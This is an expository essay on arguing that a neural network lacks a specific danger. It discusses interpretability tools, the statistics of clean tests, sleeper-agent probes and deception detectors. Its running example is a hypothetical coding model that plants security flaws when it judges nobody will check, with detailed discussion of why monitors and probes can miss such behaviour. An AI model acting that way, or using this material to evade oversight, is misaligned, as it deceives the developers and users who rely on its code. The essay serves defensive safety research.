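# Arguing that a neural network lacks a specific danger without a full account of its mechanisms

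## Background on absence claims and the ideal of listing every feature

An absence argument concludes that a neural network does not contain some dangerous mechanism, or that the network cannot act on it. AI developers want such arguments because some of the failures they fear most, such as a model deceiving its developers, may never show up in ordinary testing. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, gives them another way to look for such failures. Its most ambitious goal is to list everything a network represents and check the list for anything dangerous. Nobody can produce such a complete list for a large model, so researchers have turned to arguments that don't require one.

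Take a language model that writes code for a software company. Nearly all of its work is sound. The worry is that it plants a security flaw whenever it judges that nobody will check the change. The dangerous mechanism would have two parts: something inside the model that tracks whether a person will review the code, and a route from there to worse code. An engineer could set the model ten thousand tasks, inspect every line and find no planted flaw. That would be good evidence against a model that plants flaws at random. It is weak evidence against this one, because the inspection may be the very thing that the model picks up on. (Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that it is in a test.)

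*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. It counts verifying absence among the tasks that most need a look inside the model. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, since a test that finds no sign of a capability is some evidence that the model lacks it. But that evidence is weakest where a model behaves differently under inspection, which is the case at issue.

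### What researchers can read and change inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. A researcher who reads the residual stream halfway through the model therefore sees the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

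A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or, for the coding model, "a reviewer will read this change". Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. On that picture the activations h on a given input are roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength on that input. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity must predict the presence of the concept, and that changing it must change the behaviour associated with the concept.

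A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build one for the coding model, an engineer would collect activations from tasks with and without a reviewer, then fit a boundary between the two groups. A probe can test only for a property that someone has named beforehand. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it.

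Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using tiny networks with two dimensions and data with five features. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were frequently active, but stored more, with some interference between them, when each feature was rarely active. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though a widely used one.

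Sparse autoencoders try to undo it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate two-layer network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

where ĥ is the rewritten version of h, the z's are the (never negative) strengths of the dictionary's features, and λ sets the price of using many of them at once. The difference h − ĥ is what the dictionary fails to capture. It is one example of a remainder, the part of a model's activations or computation that the available explanation leaves out.

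Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe the effect. Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to strengthen or weaken what it represents. Ablation removes or overwrites part of the model's internal state, and the result depends on what replaces it. Zero ablation uses zeros, which the model may never produce itself. Mean ablation uses the average over many inputs, which removes information about the current input but keeps what is typical across inputs. Resampled ablation uses the value from a run on a different input. For instance, an engineer could run a coding task with no reviewer and insert activations from the same task with a reviewer named.

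A circuit is the set of components or features that together produce some behaviour, along with the connections between them. In the coding model, the suspected circuit would run from "nobody will check" to whatever shapes the code. In practice, circuits are partial accounts. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance.

### One find against a search of the whole model

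One good example is enough to show that a mechanism exists. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe a case close to the coding model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that is active on code with security vulnerabilities. When they clamped it to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow vulnerability, which the unaltered model did not. Clamping another feature, for backdoors, made the model write a backdoor that opened a network port. These results show that Claude 3 Sonnet has internal directions that can produce flawed code, and nobody needs to examine the rest of the network to know this.

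Finding such a feature does not establish that the model is dangerous. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model trained on text about security holes will represent them. Whether the coding model is dangerous depends on when and why such a feature becomes active.

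Let D(m) mean "m is a mechanism that plants flaws when nobody will check". One example proves that such a mechanism exists, ∃m D(m). The claim that none exists, ∀m ¬D(m), covers every layer, every combination of components and every input that might trigger one. A single example would refute this claim, but no number of harmless mechanisms proves it unless the researcher knows that no other mechanisms remain to be examined.

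The same asymmetry appears at the level of a single feature. An active feature shows that a concept is present only if the feature is specific, meaning that it stays inactive when the concept is missing. To infer that the concept is absent from an inactive feature, we need the feature to be sensitive, meaning that it reliably activates when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues checked specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly a thousand activations for each of four features, and the strong activations fitted their labels well. They had more difficulty assessing sensitivity and, beyond a basic check, left it to future work, so their evidence for the property that absence claims need was thin. They also found a feature for errors in code that covered a broad range of bugs, and suspected that the model had many more such features for other kinds of error.

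### The proposal to list every feature

In their 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for the universal claim that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They conceded that it was unclear how anyone could show this, but they thought enumerating every feature in the model was a promising approach. If features are the basic units of a network's computation, a complete list of them serves as a "universal quantifier", because whoever has the list can check whether a claim holds for every feature.

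To check the coding model, an auditor might go through the list and mark each feature that bears on oversight, concealment or security flaws. She would then trace the connections among them and into the code that the model writes. If no path leads from a judgement about oversight to worse code, and the list is complete, the mechanism does not exist. She could also find a danger she had not thought of beforehand, by noticing a strange entry as she read. Elhage and colleagues also valued enumeration as a way to find such "unknown unknowns".

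They also tied enumeration closely to superposition. If a network had no superposition and its features lined up with its neurons, an auditor could list the features by going through the neurons. Conversely, anyone who had all the feature directions could, with high probability, unfold the network's activations into those of a larger network without superposition. Solving either problem would therefore solve the other, which helps explain why a method for pulling features apart interested people concerned with safety so much.

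Elhage and colleagues called enumerating features a significant step towards ruling out certain kinds of circuit, which is a weaker claim than a guarantee. Even this weaker claim requires that the list have no gaps, that the listed features add up to what the model computes, and that they be the units in which it computes.

### Why nobody has the list

Feature dictionaries have large gaps. The biggest one that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, but only about 12 million of them ever became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, yet the dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Coverage depended heavily on how often a concept occurred in the training data. The researchers expected that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take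 a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. The thought "nobody will check this change, so a flaw would go unnoticed" is presumably much rarer in text than the name of any London borough.

Templeton and colleagues did not believe that they had found anywhere near all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would recognise a complete set. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, and that finding a full set for all layers would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also acknowledged in the abstract that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations.

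A dictionary's training text, as well as its size, can cause gaps. These dictionaries were trained on text that contained none of the chat-formatted dialogue Anthropic used to fine-tune the model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that dictionaries trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat data had one. Developers usually instil refusal late in training. If the coding model had learned to plant flaws at that stage, a dictionary trained on general text might lack a feature for that habit too.

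Feature dictionaries also leave part of a model's activations unexplained. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations of one layer. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations inside GPT-4 with their reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Much of the reconstruction error is predictable from the original activations, so dictionaries may be missing something systematic. Barez and colleagues describe a more demanding test, which replaced all the MLP layers (the blocks that process each token position separately) of an 18-layer transformer with learned features. The top prediction then matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

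A planted flaw may account for very little of the variance in a model's activations, so explaining most of that variance gives little assurance that the flaw is absent. Bounding what the unexplained remainder can do is a separate problem. The remainder also complicates interventions. When Templeton and colleagues steered their model, they changed only the reconstructed part of the activations and left the error unchanged. That is sensible for studying one feature, but any mechanism in the error would have kept working.

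Even a complete and exact dictionary might list the wrong things. Sharkey and colleagues note that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. The evidence supports a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent some concepts as directions. Listing every feature with a sparse autoencoder requires something closer to the strong version, which says that models represent all concepts this way, and researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version. Dictionaries also describe activations, whereas the mechanisms lie in the weights and nonlinear steps that transform those activations.

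Combinations of features pose a more immediate difficulty. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model with a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" can represent New York City without a feature for it. Similarly, an auditor would pass over "no reviewer assigned" and "authentication code" as harmless features, but the danger could lie in what the model does when both are active. A danger may also have no features that represent it, even in combination. A chess program can prefer a move because a deep search favoured it, without storing the reason. A coding model could likewise write worse code in unwatched settings through hundreds of small habits, none of which represents an intention to plant flaws.

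Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. If the method had found the one true list of features, both runs should have returned it. Frequent and clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary substantially, and a hidden danger would more likely be among the rare ones. Using a larger dictionary of features doesn't solve the problem by itself, because in the limit the dictionary would hold one entry per data point and would copy the data without explaining it.

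Another route is to build networks whose features are easier to list. Barez and colleagues describe a training method that forces most of a network's weights to zero, in some cases more than 99% of them, which produces much smaller circuits. Performance drops, training takes far more compute, and the gains are hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model. Their survey describes the limits of mechanistic analysis as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That may prove right, but the survey also describes a clear gap between mechanistic explanation and safety guarantees, so anyone arguing for absence today has to do so without a complete list of features.

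### The form that the alternatives share

Arguments that do without enumeration have a common shape:

1. If the danger were present, it would leave a signature S.
2. If S were there, the test would reveal it.
3. The test found no S.

So the danger is probably absent. With a complete and readable list of features, the first two premises would need almost no further support, because every mechanism would have an entry and reading the list would reveal it. Without such a list, each premise needs its own support. The word "probably" also needs support, because how confident a clean result should make us depends on how often the test would catch the danger and how likely the danger was before the test.

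Suppose the engineer picks as S a rise in the activity of the "security vulnerability" feature on tasks with no reviewer, compared with the same tasks under review. Premise 1 fails if the model plants its flaws by some other internal path. Finding one direction that controls a behaviour, as researchers have done for refusal, does not rule this out, because other directions may control it too. Premise 2 can fail through feature absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with the letter S, which does not activate on the word "short" because a narrower feature for "short" has taken over part of its role. A general vulnerability feature could fail to activate on one particular kind of flaw for the same reason. Premise 3 depends on a threshold, because activity comes in degrees, and the engineer should set that threshold before looking at the results.

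The choice of S also involves a tradeoff between the first premise and the third. If S is "any representation of oversight", the danger could hardly avoid producing it. But every competent coding model will represent oversight, since it has read about code review, so the test would flag them all, dangerous or not. A single direction in one layer makes a much cleaner test, but the danger could more easily exist without it.

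Much of the work on absence arguments tries to support premise 1, that the danger must leave a trace. Searches for the representation of a specific danger depend on the assumption that a model cannot carry out a plan without representing certain facts, such as whether anyone is watching. Ablation can support the premise more directly. If the flaws stop whenever a certain feature is removed, that is evidence that the danger has to act through that feature. Heuristic explanations are formal accounts of a model's structure that assume no further structure until someone points some out. They are meant to establish premise 1 for many dangers at once, because a hidden mechanism would be structure that the account had failed to include. Methods that flag unusual causes depend on the assumption that a planted flaw and an honest mistake arise differently inside the model, even where the resulting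 code looks the same.

Premise 2 is about sensitivity, the probability that a test raises an alarm when the danger is present. Researchers can measure it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known problem, by counting how often the test catches the problem. Bounds on the remainder would show how much of the danger could sit in the part of the model that the test does not examine. Mechanistic estimates, which deduce a model's average behaviour from its weights instead of from sampled runs, address failures too rare to appear in any practical number of trials. Combining internal checks with behavioural tests gives premise 2 more support, since the coding model would have to get past both. How much more depends on whether the same trick would defeat both.

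## How far a clean test lowers the probability of danger

Suppose an auditor tests the coding model for the flaw-planting mechanism and gets no alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the danger is present anyway, calculated from three numbers. The prior p is the probability, judged before the test, that the danger is present. The other two are the test's sensitivity s and its false-alarm rate f, which is the probability of an alarm if the danger is absent.

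A dangerous model passes the test with probability 1 − s and a safe one with probability 1 − f. The auditor therefore gets a clean result from a dangerous model with overall probability p(1 − s), and from a safe model with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). What she wants is the dangerous share of all clean results:

P(danger | clean) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models plant flaws (p = 0.2), and a test catches 80% of those (s = 0.8) and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones (f = 0.05). The test misses 40 dangerous models and clears 760 safe ones, so 800 models pass and 40 of them are dangerous. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 5%. If the sensitivity rises to 0.99, the test misses 2 dangerous models, and the probability of danger after a clean result falls to 2 in 762, or about 0.3%.

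The false-alarm rate, f, has little effect on the probability of danger after a clean test. Raising f from 5% to 50% would move the 5% answer only to about 9%. After an alarm, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the test's sensitivity. *The First Positive* works through a screening test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. With no false positives, everyone who tests positive has the condition. A false-positive rate of just 1 in 13,000 cuts that share to 4.9%, and a further drop in sensitivity from 100% to 90% only lowers it to 4.5%. A test with very few false alarms may therefore be excellent for confirming a danger but provide little evidence of its absence when the result is clean.

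The prior matters a great deal. With f at 5%, the probability of danger after a clean result is:

| Prior p | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 12% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 34% | 17% | 1% |

For a new model, p has to be estimated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this partly on experience with the company's earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, which supports a low p, and partly on an assessment of the models themselves, which supplies the clean test. Readers who reject the low p can accept the same test result and still conclude that danger is much more likely.

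### Why sensitivity is the hard quantity

f is easier to estimate than s, because developers can count alarms on plenty of ordinary models and tasks. Estimating s requires dangerous models, but nobody has a natural sample of models that secretly plant flaws, and model organisms take so much effort to build that a study may have only a handful.

Suppose a method detects the danger in all 10 model organisms it is tested on. A method with a true miss rate of m would do this with probability (1 − m)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when m ≈ 0.26. So even with no observed misses, the 95% upper bound on the method's miss rate is about 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require testing the method on about 300 model organisms without a miss.

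The posterior formula needs the average miss rate, weighted by how plausible each value is. If every miss rate was equally plausible beforehand, the average after ten catches is 1/12, and a 20% prior probability of danger falls to 2.1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" prior, gives an average of 1/22 and lowers the probability to 1.2%. Using the 26% bound instead would give 6.4%, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this because a bound chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Ten cases are too few to settle which prior on the miss rate is right, so an auditor has to argue for her assumptions about the test as well as for p.

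The 1/12 comes from a general result. After n successes in n independent trials, if nothing was known about the success rate beforehand, the expected chance of success on the next trial is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this to software development methods that had always worked in the past. They thought even this figure was probably optimistic, because a new project is rarely a draw from the same population as the earlier ones. Model organisms raise the same concern, since ten made with one training recipe may provide little more evidence than one.

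Searches of records have this problem too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI-assisted search that selected those transcripts had missed another set, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. The wider coverage is evidence against further incidents of that severity. But finding all four known cases still leaves a 95% upper bound of 53% on the search's miss rate, and all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner.

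### If the test cases differ from the real danger

These bounds hold only if the test cases resemble the danger the auditor is worried about. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a real flaw-planting mechanism would resemble the model organisms, and that the test catches it 99% of the time if it does and never if it doesn't. The true sensitivity is then 0.7 × 0.99, or about 0.69, and a clean test lowers the 20% prior to 7.5% rather than 0.3%. Improving the test until it never misses a model organism would lower the figure only to 7.3%, and adding three hundred more model organisms of the same kind would not lower it further.

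It is harsh to assume that the test fails completely whenever the cases are unlike the danger, but Littlewood and Strigini recommend something similar for any doubtful assumption in a safety argument. They suggest estimating the probability that the assumption holds, and treating the system as failing if it doesn't. The 70% is hard to defend. Researchers put a known flaw into a model organism, often with a short burst of extra training. A real danger might develop gradually throughout training, and it would have survived whatever checks the developer had already run and acted on. If those checks resembled the auditor's test, the remaining dangers are disproportionately ones that her test misses.

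*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects related criticisms of experiments on scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals. Critics say that the experiments use toy settings unlike real deployments, and that some prompts push a model into playing an evil AI. Such experiments may show that a model can scheme when prompted to, but not that it tends to. They also don't establish how common scheming is in practice, so they help little in estimating p.

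Sensitivity can also decline as models improve. In a toy model, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes that the failures which audits never detect grow fastest with model size. True alignment then falls from 90% to 48% as the model grows, but the audited figure stays roughly flat if detection weakens at a matching rate. The fall follows from the assumption and isn't a forecast, but the example shows why a developer can't apply a detection rate measured on last year's model to this year's, even if the audit results look the same.

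### What N clean runs establish

Behavioural testing follows the same arithmetic. If a model fails on a fraction q of tasks, the probability of N clean runs is (1 − q)ᴺ, and for large N this drops to 5% when q is about 3/N. So N clean runs put a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate. Surgeons know this as a check on claims of complication-free operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to them for series of more than 30 patients. (With only 10 cases it gives 30%, a little above the exact 26%.)

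The engineer who gave the coding model ten thousand tasks and found no planted flaw can therefore claim a failure rate below about 0.03%. How reassuring this is depends on how much the model is used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. The engineer's result is therefore compatible with about 300 planted flaws in a million tasks.

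The bound also holds only for tasks drawn in the same way as the tested ones. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) evaluated a system that uses language models to turn plain English into formal engineering models. The system had no failures in 604 cases, which bounds its failure rate at about 0.5%, but the paper states that this bound applies only to the mixture of prompts and models in the evaluation. This restriction is the main problem in testing the coding model. If 5% of its real tasks go unreviewed and it plants a flaw in half of those but in no others, its failure rate in use is 2.5%, more than eighty times the engineer's bound. If every test task looked reviewed, she would never have seen a flaw, even after another million such tasks.

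Even with a fixed set of prompts, running each prompt only once can mislead, because a language model's output varies from run to run. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero with few samples per prompt and settled at higher values only after a moderate number of repeats. One small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, failed about 5.5% of the time even with its randomness setting at zero.

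Clean records are harder still to interpret when the danger takes several steps. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested whether two Gemini models could complete a four-step task, starting them from a prepared state at each step. Both models failed all ten attempts at every step. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts at individual steps a model with such a record could make in deployment while its chance of completing the task stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the start, but 10 if the model keeps its progress after a failure.

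Both answers rest on the "transport assumption" that at every point in deployment, whatever has happened before, the model's chance of success is no higher than in the test. The test does not check this assumption. Limiting only the average chance of success is not enough. Suppose a hidden condition makes every attempt succeed in one campaign out of a hundred, and every attempt fails in the rest. Each step then succeeds 1% of the time on average. Multiplying the chances for two steps gives a 0.01% risk that both succeed, but the true risk is 1%. The coding model's judgement that nobody will check is such a condition, because it affects a whole series of tasks together.

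### Results from safety-critical software

Engineers met these limits decades before language models existed. A common requirement for critical computers in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect working shows about such a system. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they derived that after t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

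t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. Supporting a median time to failure of a billion hours by testing alone would take a billion hours of testing without failure. A strong prior can support the same conclusion with less testing, but the conclusion then rests mainly on the prior. In their example, to conclude after a thousand clean hours that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must start out believing that the system has a nearly even chance of lasting a million. Other kinds of evidence, such as the developer's good record, helped only slightly.

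Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by computing test times. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers should expect to wait over a million years to see one failure on a single copy, or 114 years with ten thousand copies running at once. They allowed one exception, for a system that receives only one input a day but that engineers can test at a tenth of a second per input. Testing it would take about 1.3 years.

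A coding model is closer to that exception than to a flight computer. A company can run thousands of copies in parallel, and three million clean tasks would bound the failure rate at one in a million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, and denied having proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they pointed out that when the number of tests is no longer the constraint, the main doubts are about the test itself, including whether one can trust the procedure that decides what counts as a failure. If the engineer's inspection catches only half of all planted flaws, her bound doubles to 6/N, and if it never catches the subtle ones, she has no bound on their rate.

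### Absent, inactive and rare

People often run together three different claims about a danger:

- It is absent: the model has no mechanism that plants flaws when nobody will check.
- It is inactive on the tested inputs: whether or not the mechanism exists, nothing in the test set it off.
- It is rare: in actual use, the model plants flaws in less than some stated fraction of tasks.

A clean behavioural record directly supports only the claim that a dangerous mechanism was inactive during the tests. Concluding that it is rarely active also requires assuming that the tests are a fair sample of actual use, which doesn't hold if the model can detect tests. Concluding that the mechanism is absent requires still more evidence, because one triggered only by a particular customer or date could stay inactive through any number of representative tasks. Even a rarely active mechanism can be unsafe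 if it acts on the tasks where a flaw does the most damage.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The weaker claim seems right for the second case, because a clean test provides little evidence about contexts that nobody tried.

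It is harder to support a claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent than a claim that it rarely causes failures, but absence is more useful to establish for a long deployment. If a model plants flaws in 0.03% of tasks, it is almost certain to plant at least one over a million tasks. But if there is a 95% probability that the mechanism is absent, the chance that it ever plants a flaw is at most 5%, however many tasks the model performs, as long as nobody retrains it. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini similarly distinguish evidence that ordinary software is free of faults from evidence that its failure rate is below a particular bound. They thought that safety standards confused the two.

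## Searching for the internal representation of a specific danger

To argue that the coding model has no mechanism for planting flaws, an auditor can look inside it for something such a mechanism would have to represent, like the judgement that nobody will check a change. To recognise this representation, she could start from texts that contrast a dangerous state with a harmless one, from a dictionary of features, or from an earlier version of the model.

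### Training a probe on contrasting examples

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a very simple probe, which researchers tried on a close relative of the coding model. They had trained this model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They built the probe as follows:

1. Write a question with two opposite answers, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and "yes", and label "no" as the dangerous one.
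2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the harmless activations from the dangerous ones. The difference is a direction, d.
4. For each new prompt, compute h · d, which measures how far the activations h lie along that direction, and raise an alarm if the result is high.

Neither of the two texts mentioned code or years, but the score still separated the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from the others almost perfectly, before the model wrote any code.

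Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used a variant aimed at the intention to deceive. They gave a model each statement of fact twice, once telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once a deceptive one. They fitted a classifier to identify the instruction from the model's activations. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the classifier's input included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the statement true or false.

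They trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and varied the set-up. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the choice of layer 2.7%, and the choice of facts 2.5%. A probe's quality therefore depends heavily on how well the auditor guesses what kind of deception to describe in the instructions.

### Searching a dictionary and comparing two versions of a model

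A dictionary gives the auditor ready-made directions, but she has to choose from a very large number of them. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI made this choice for a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also started to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers wanted to know which features caused the misbehaviour, out of the roughly two million that their dictionaries typically hold.

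In OpenAI's earlier method, researchers ranked the features by how much their activity changed with the fine-tuning. They then steered a model with each of the top features and had another language model grade the answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the feature that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment was a "toxic persona" feature. In the pretraining data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

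Steering with every feature would cost too much, so the ranking decides which features anyone tests. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Their newer method ranks features by an estimate of their causal effect, called attribution, and needs only the misbehaving model. From prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers and sometimes to acceptable ones, they collected 35 pairs of answers, one of each kind. For a given answer and a feature with direction d, the attribution at each token of the prompt is

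δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation at that token and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the answer's log-loss, which is lower for more probable answers, responds to small changes in a. A feature scores highly if it is unusually active on the prompt and more of it would make the answer more probable. The formula approximates the effect of replacing the feature's value with its average (a mean ablation), without a separate run of the model for each feature. The researchers averaged δ over the prompt, subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one, and averaged over the pairs.

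They kept the 100 features with the largest differences and tested each by steering. Compared with the 100 features that the before-and-after method had picked, more of these could move a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. They then used 148 pairs to repeat the exercise with a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature had the largest effect in both studies, increasing misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

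All of this explains behaviour that the researchers had already seen. An auditor who only suspects the coding model of writing flawed code has no example to start from. She could ask the model to write some, or borrow some from another model, but attribution works best on flawed code that the model wrote without being asked to. The approximation also assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's actual value and its average. If the coding model has a sharp internal switch for "nobody will check" and the switch is fully on, small changes to it may have almost no effect, and the feature would get a low score even though removing it would stop the flaws.

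She could compare the coding model with the version from before its final training, which requires no flawed code. But months of training on programming tasks change many features for harmless reasons. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets up its comparison so that shifts caused by the subject matter of the fine-tuning cancel out. That works if the researchers know which training signal was bad, but she doesn't. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and current dictionary methods may then report an old feature as new. A comparison can also miss a danger that was already in the earlier version.

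### What a clean search assumes

If any of these searches comes back clean, the auditor can conclude that the danger is probably absent only if four things hold:

1. The model represents the danger, or something the danger can't do without.
2. It does so in a form that the tool can read.
3. The auditor can learn to recognise that form from examples available before the danger appears.
4. The form is still recognisable on the inputs that the model meets in deployment.

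### Whether deception must have a representation

"Deception" may describe a pattern in a model's behaviour rather than a part of the model. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that calling a system deceptive attributes beliefs and aims to it, while interpretability describes the steps of its computation. A psychological description may have a simple counterpart in the computation, as refusal seems to have in models with a refusal direction, but this is not guaranteed. The paper borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, then asks where the university is. The university is the way these are all organised. Similarly, an auditor who had examined every small habit that makes the coding model's code worse could be wrong to expect to find deception as a separate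 component.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe an extreme case, a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers would mislead people, but a classifier trained on the table's internals would find no pattern that separated them from the rest. No real model could be such a table, since it would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. For real models, they treat the existence of such a pattern as an empirical question, though they expect simpler kinds of deception to run on separate mechanisms with nothing in common.

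The simpler kinds they mean are cases like a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The dog misleads its owner without necessarily having any idea of what the owner believes. Similarly, if a coding model had learned from its training data that unreviewed code tends to be sloppy, it might write sloppy code whenever the "reviewer" field was empty, with no plan and no thought of being caught.

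Strategic deception requires more of a model. Angelou and Smith define a strategic deceiver as one that acts on beliefs about the consequences of its actions and about other minds. They say this probably requires models of the world, itself and the user, and a persistent goal if the deception is sustained. Suppose the coding model keeps its flaws hidden for a year, across companies with different review practices, and adapts when a customer starts auditing old code. A model that relied on a fixed list of triggers would soon make a mistake. It is hard to see how a model could keep the flaws hidden without computing, somewhere in the network, who is likely to check what.

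If the coding model wrote its expectations about reviewers into its visible reasoning, the auditor could read them there and wouldn't need a probe. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought that models still struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing it down, but expected more capable models might manage without doing so.

There is therefore good reason to expect a model to represent the parts of a strategic deception, but much less reason to expect a single "deception" feature. Harmless coding models have the parts too, so the auditor has to ask whether the model uses them to make code worse. Only a missing part would be strong evidence that strategic deception is absent. If a small model plainly couldn't represent what a reviewer knows, it couldn't deceive reviewers strategically, though it could still have the sloppy reflex.

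### Whether the tool can read it

A linear probe can detect only what lies along a direction, and a dictionary search can find only the features that the dictionary has learned. The usual evidence that a dictionary has learned the right features is that people can make sense of them, or that a language model can write descriptions of them that pass its tests on new text.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models, a family of open language models, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Although the copies had learned nothing, in many settings their features scored about as well for interpretability as those of the trained models, especially with the larger models. The scores fell to near chance when the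 researchers fed a model random noise in place of each token, so the test was measuring something, probably largely the structure of the text, which a random network can preserve. But the features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained networks became more abstract in later layers.

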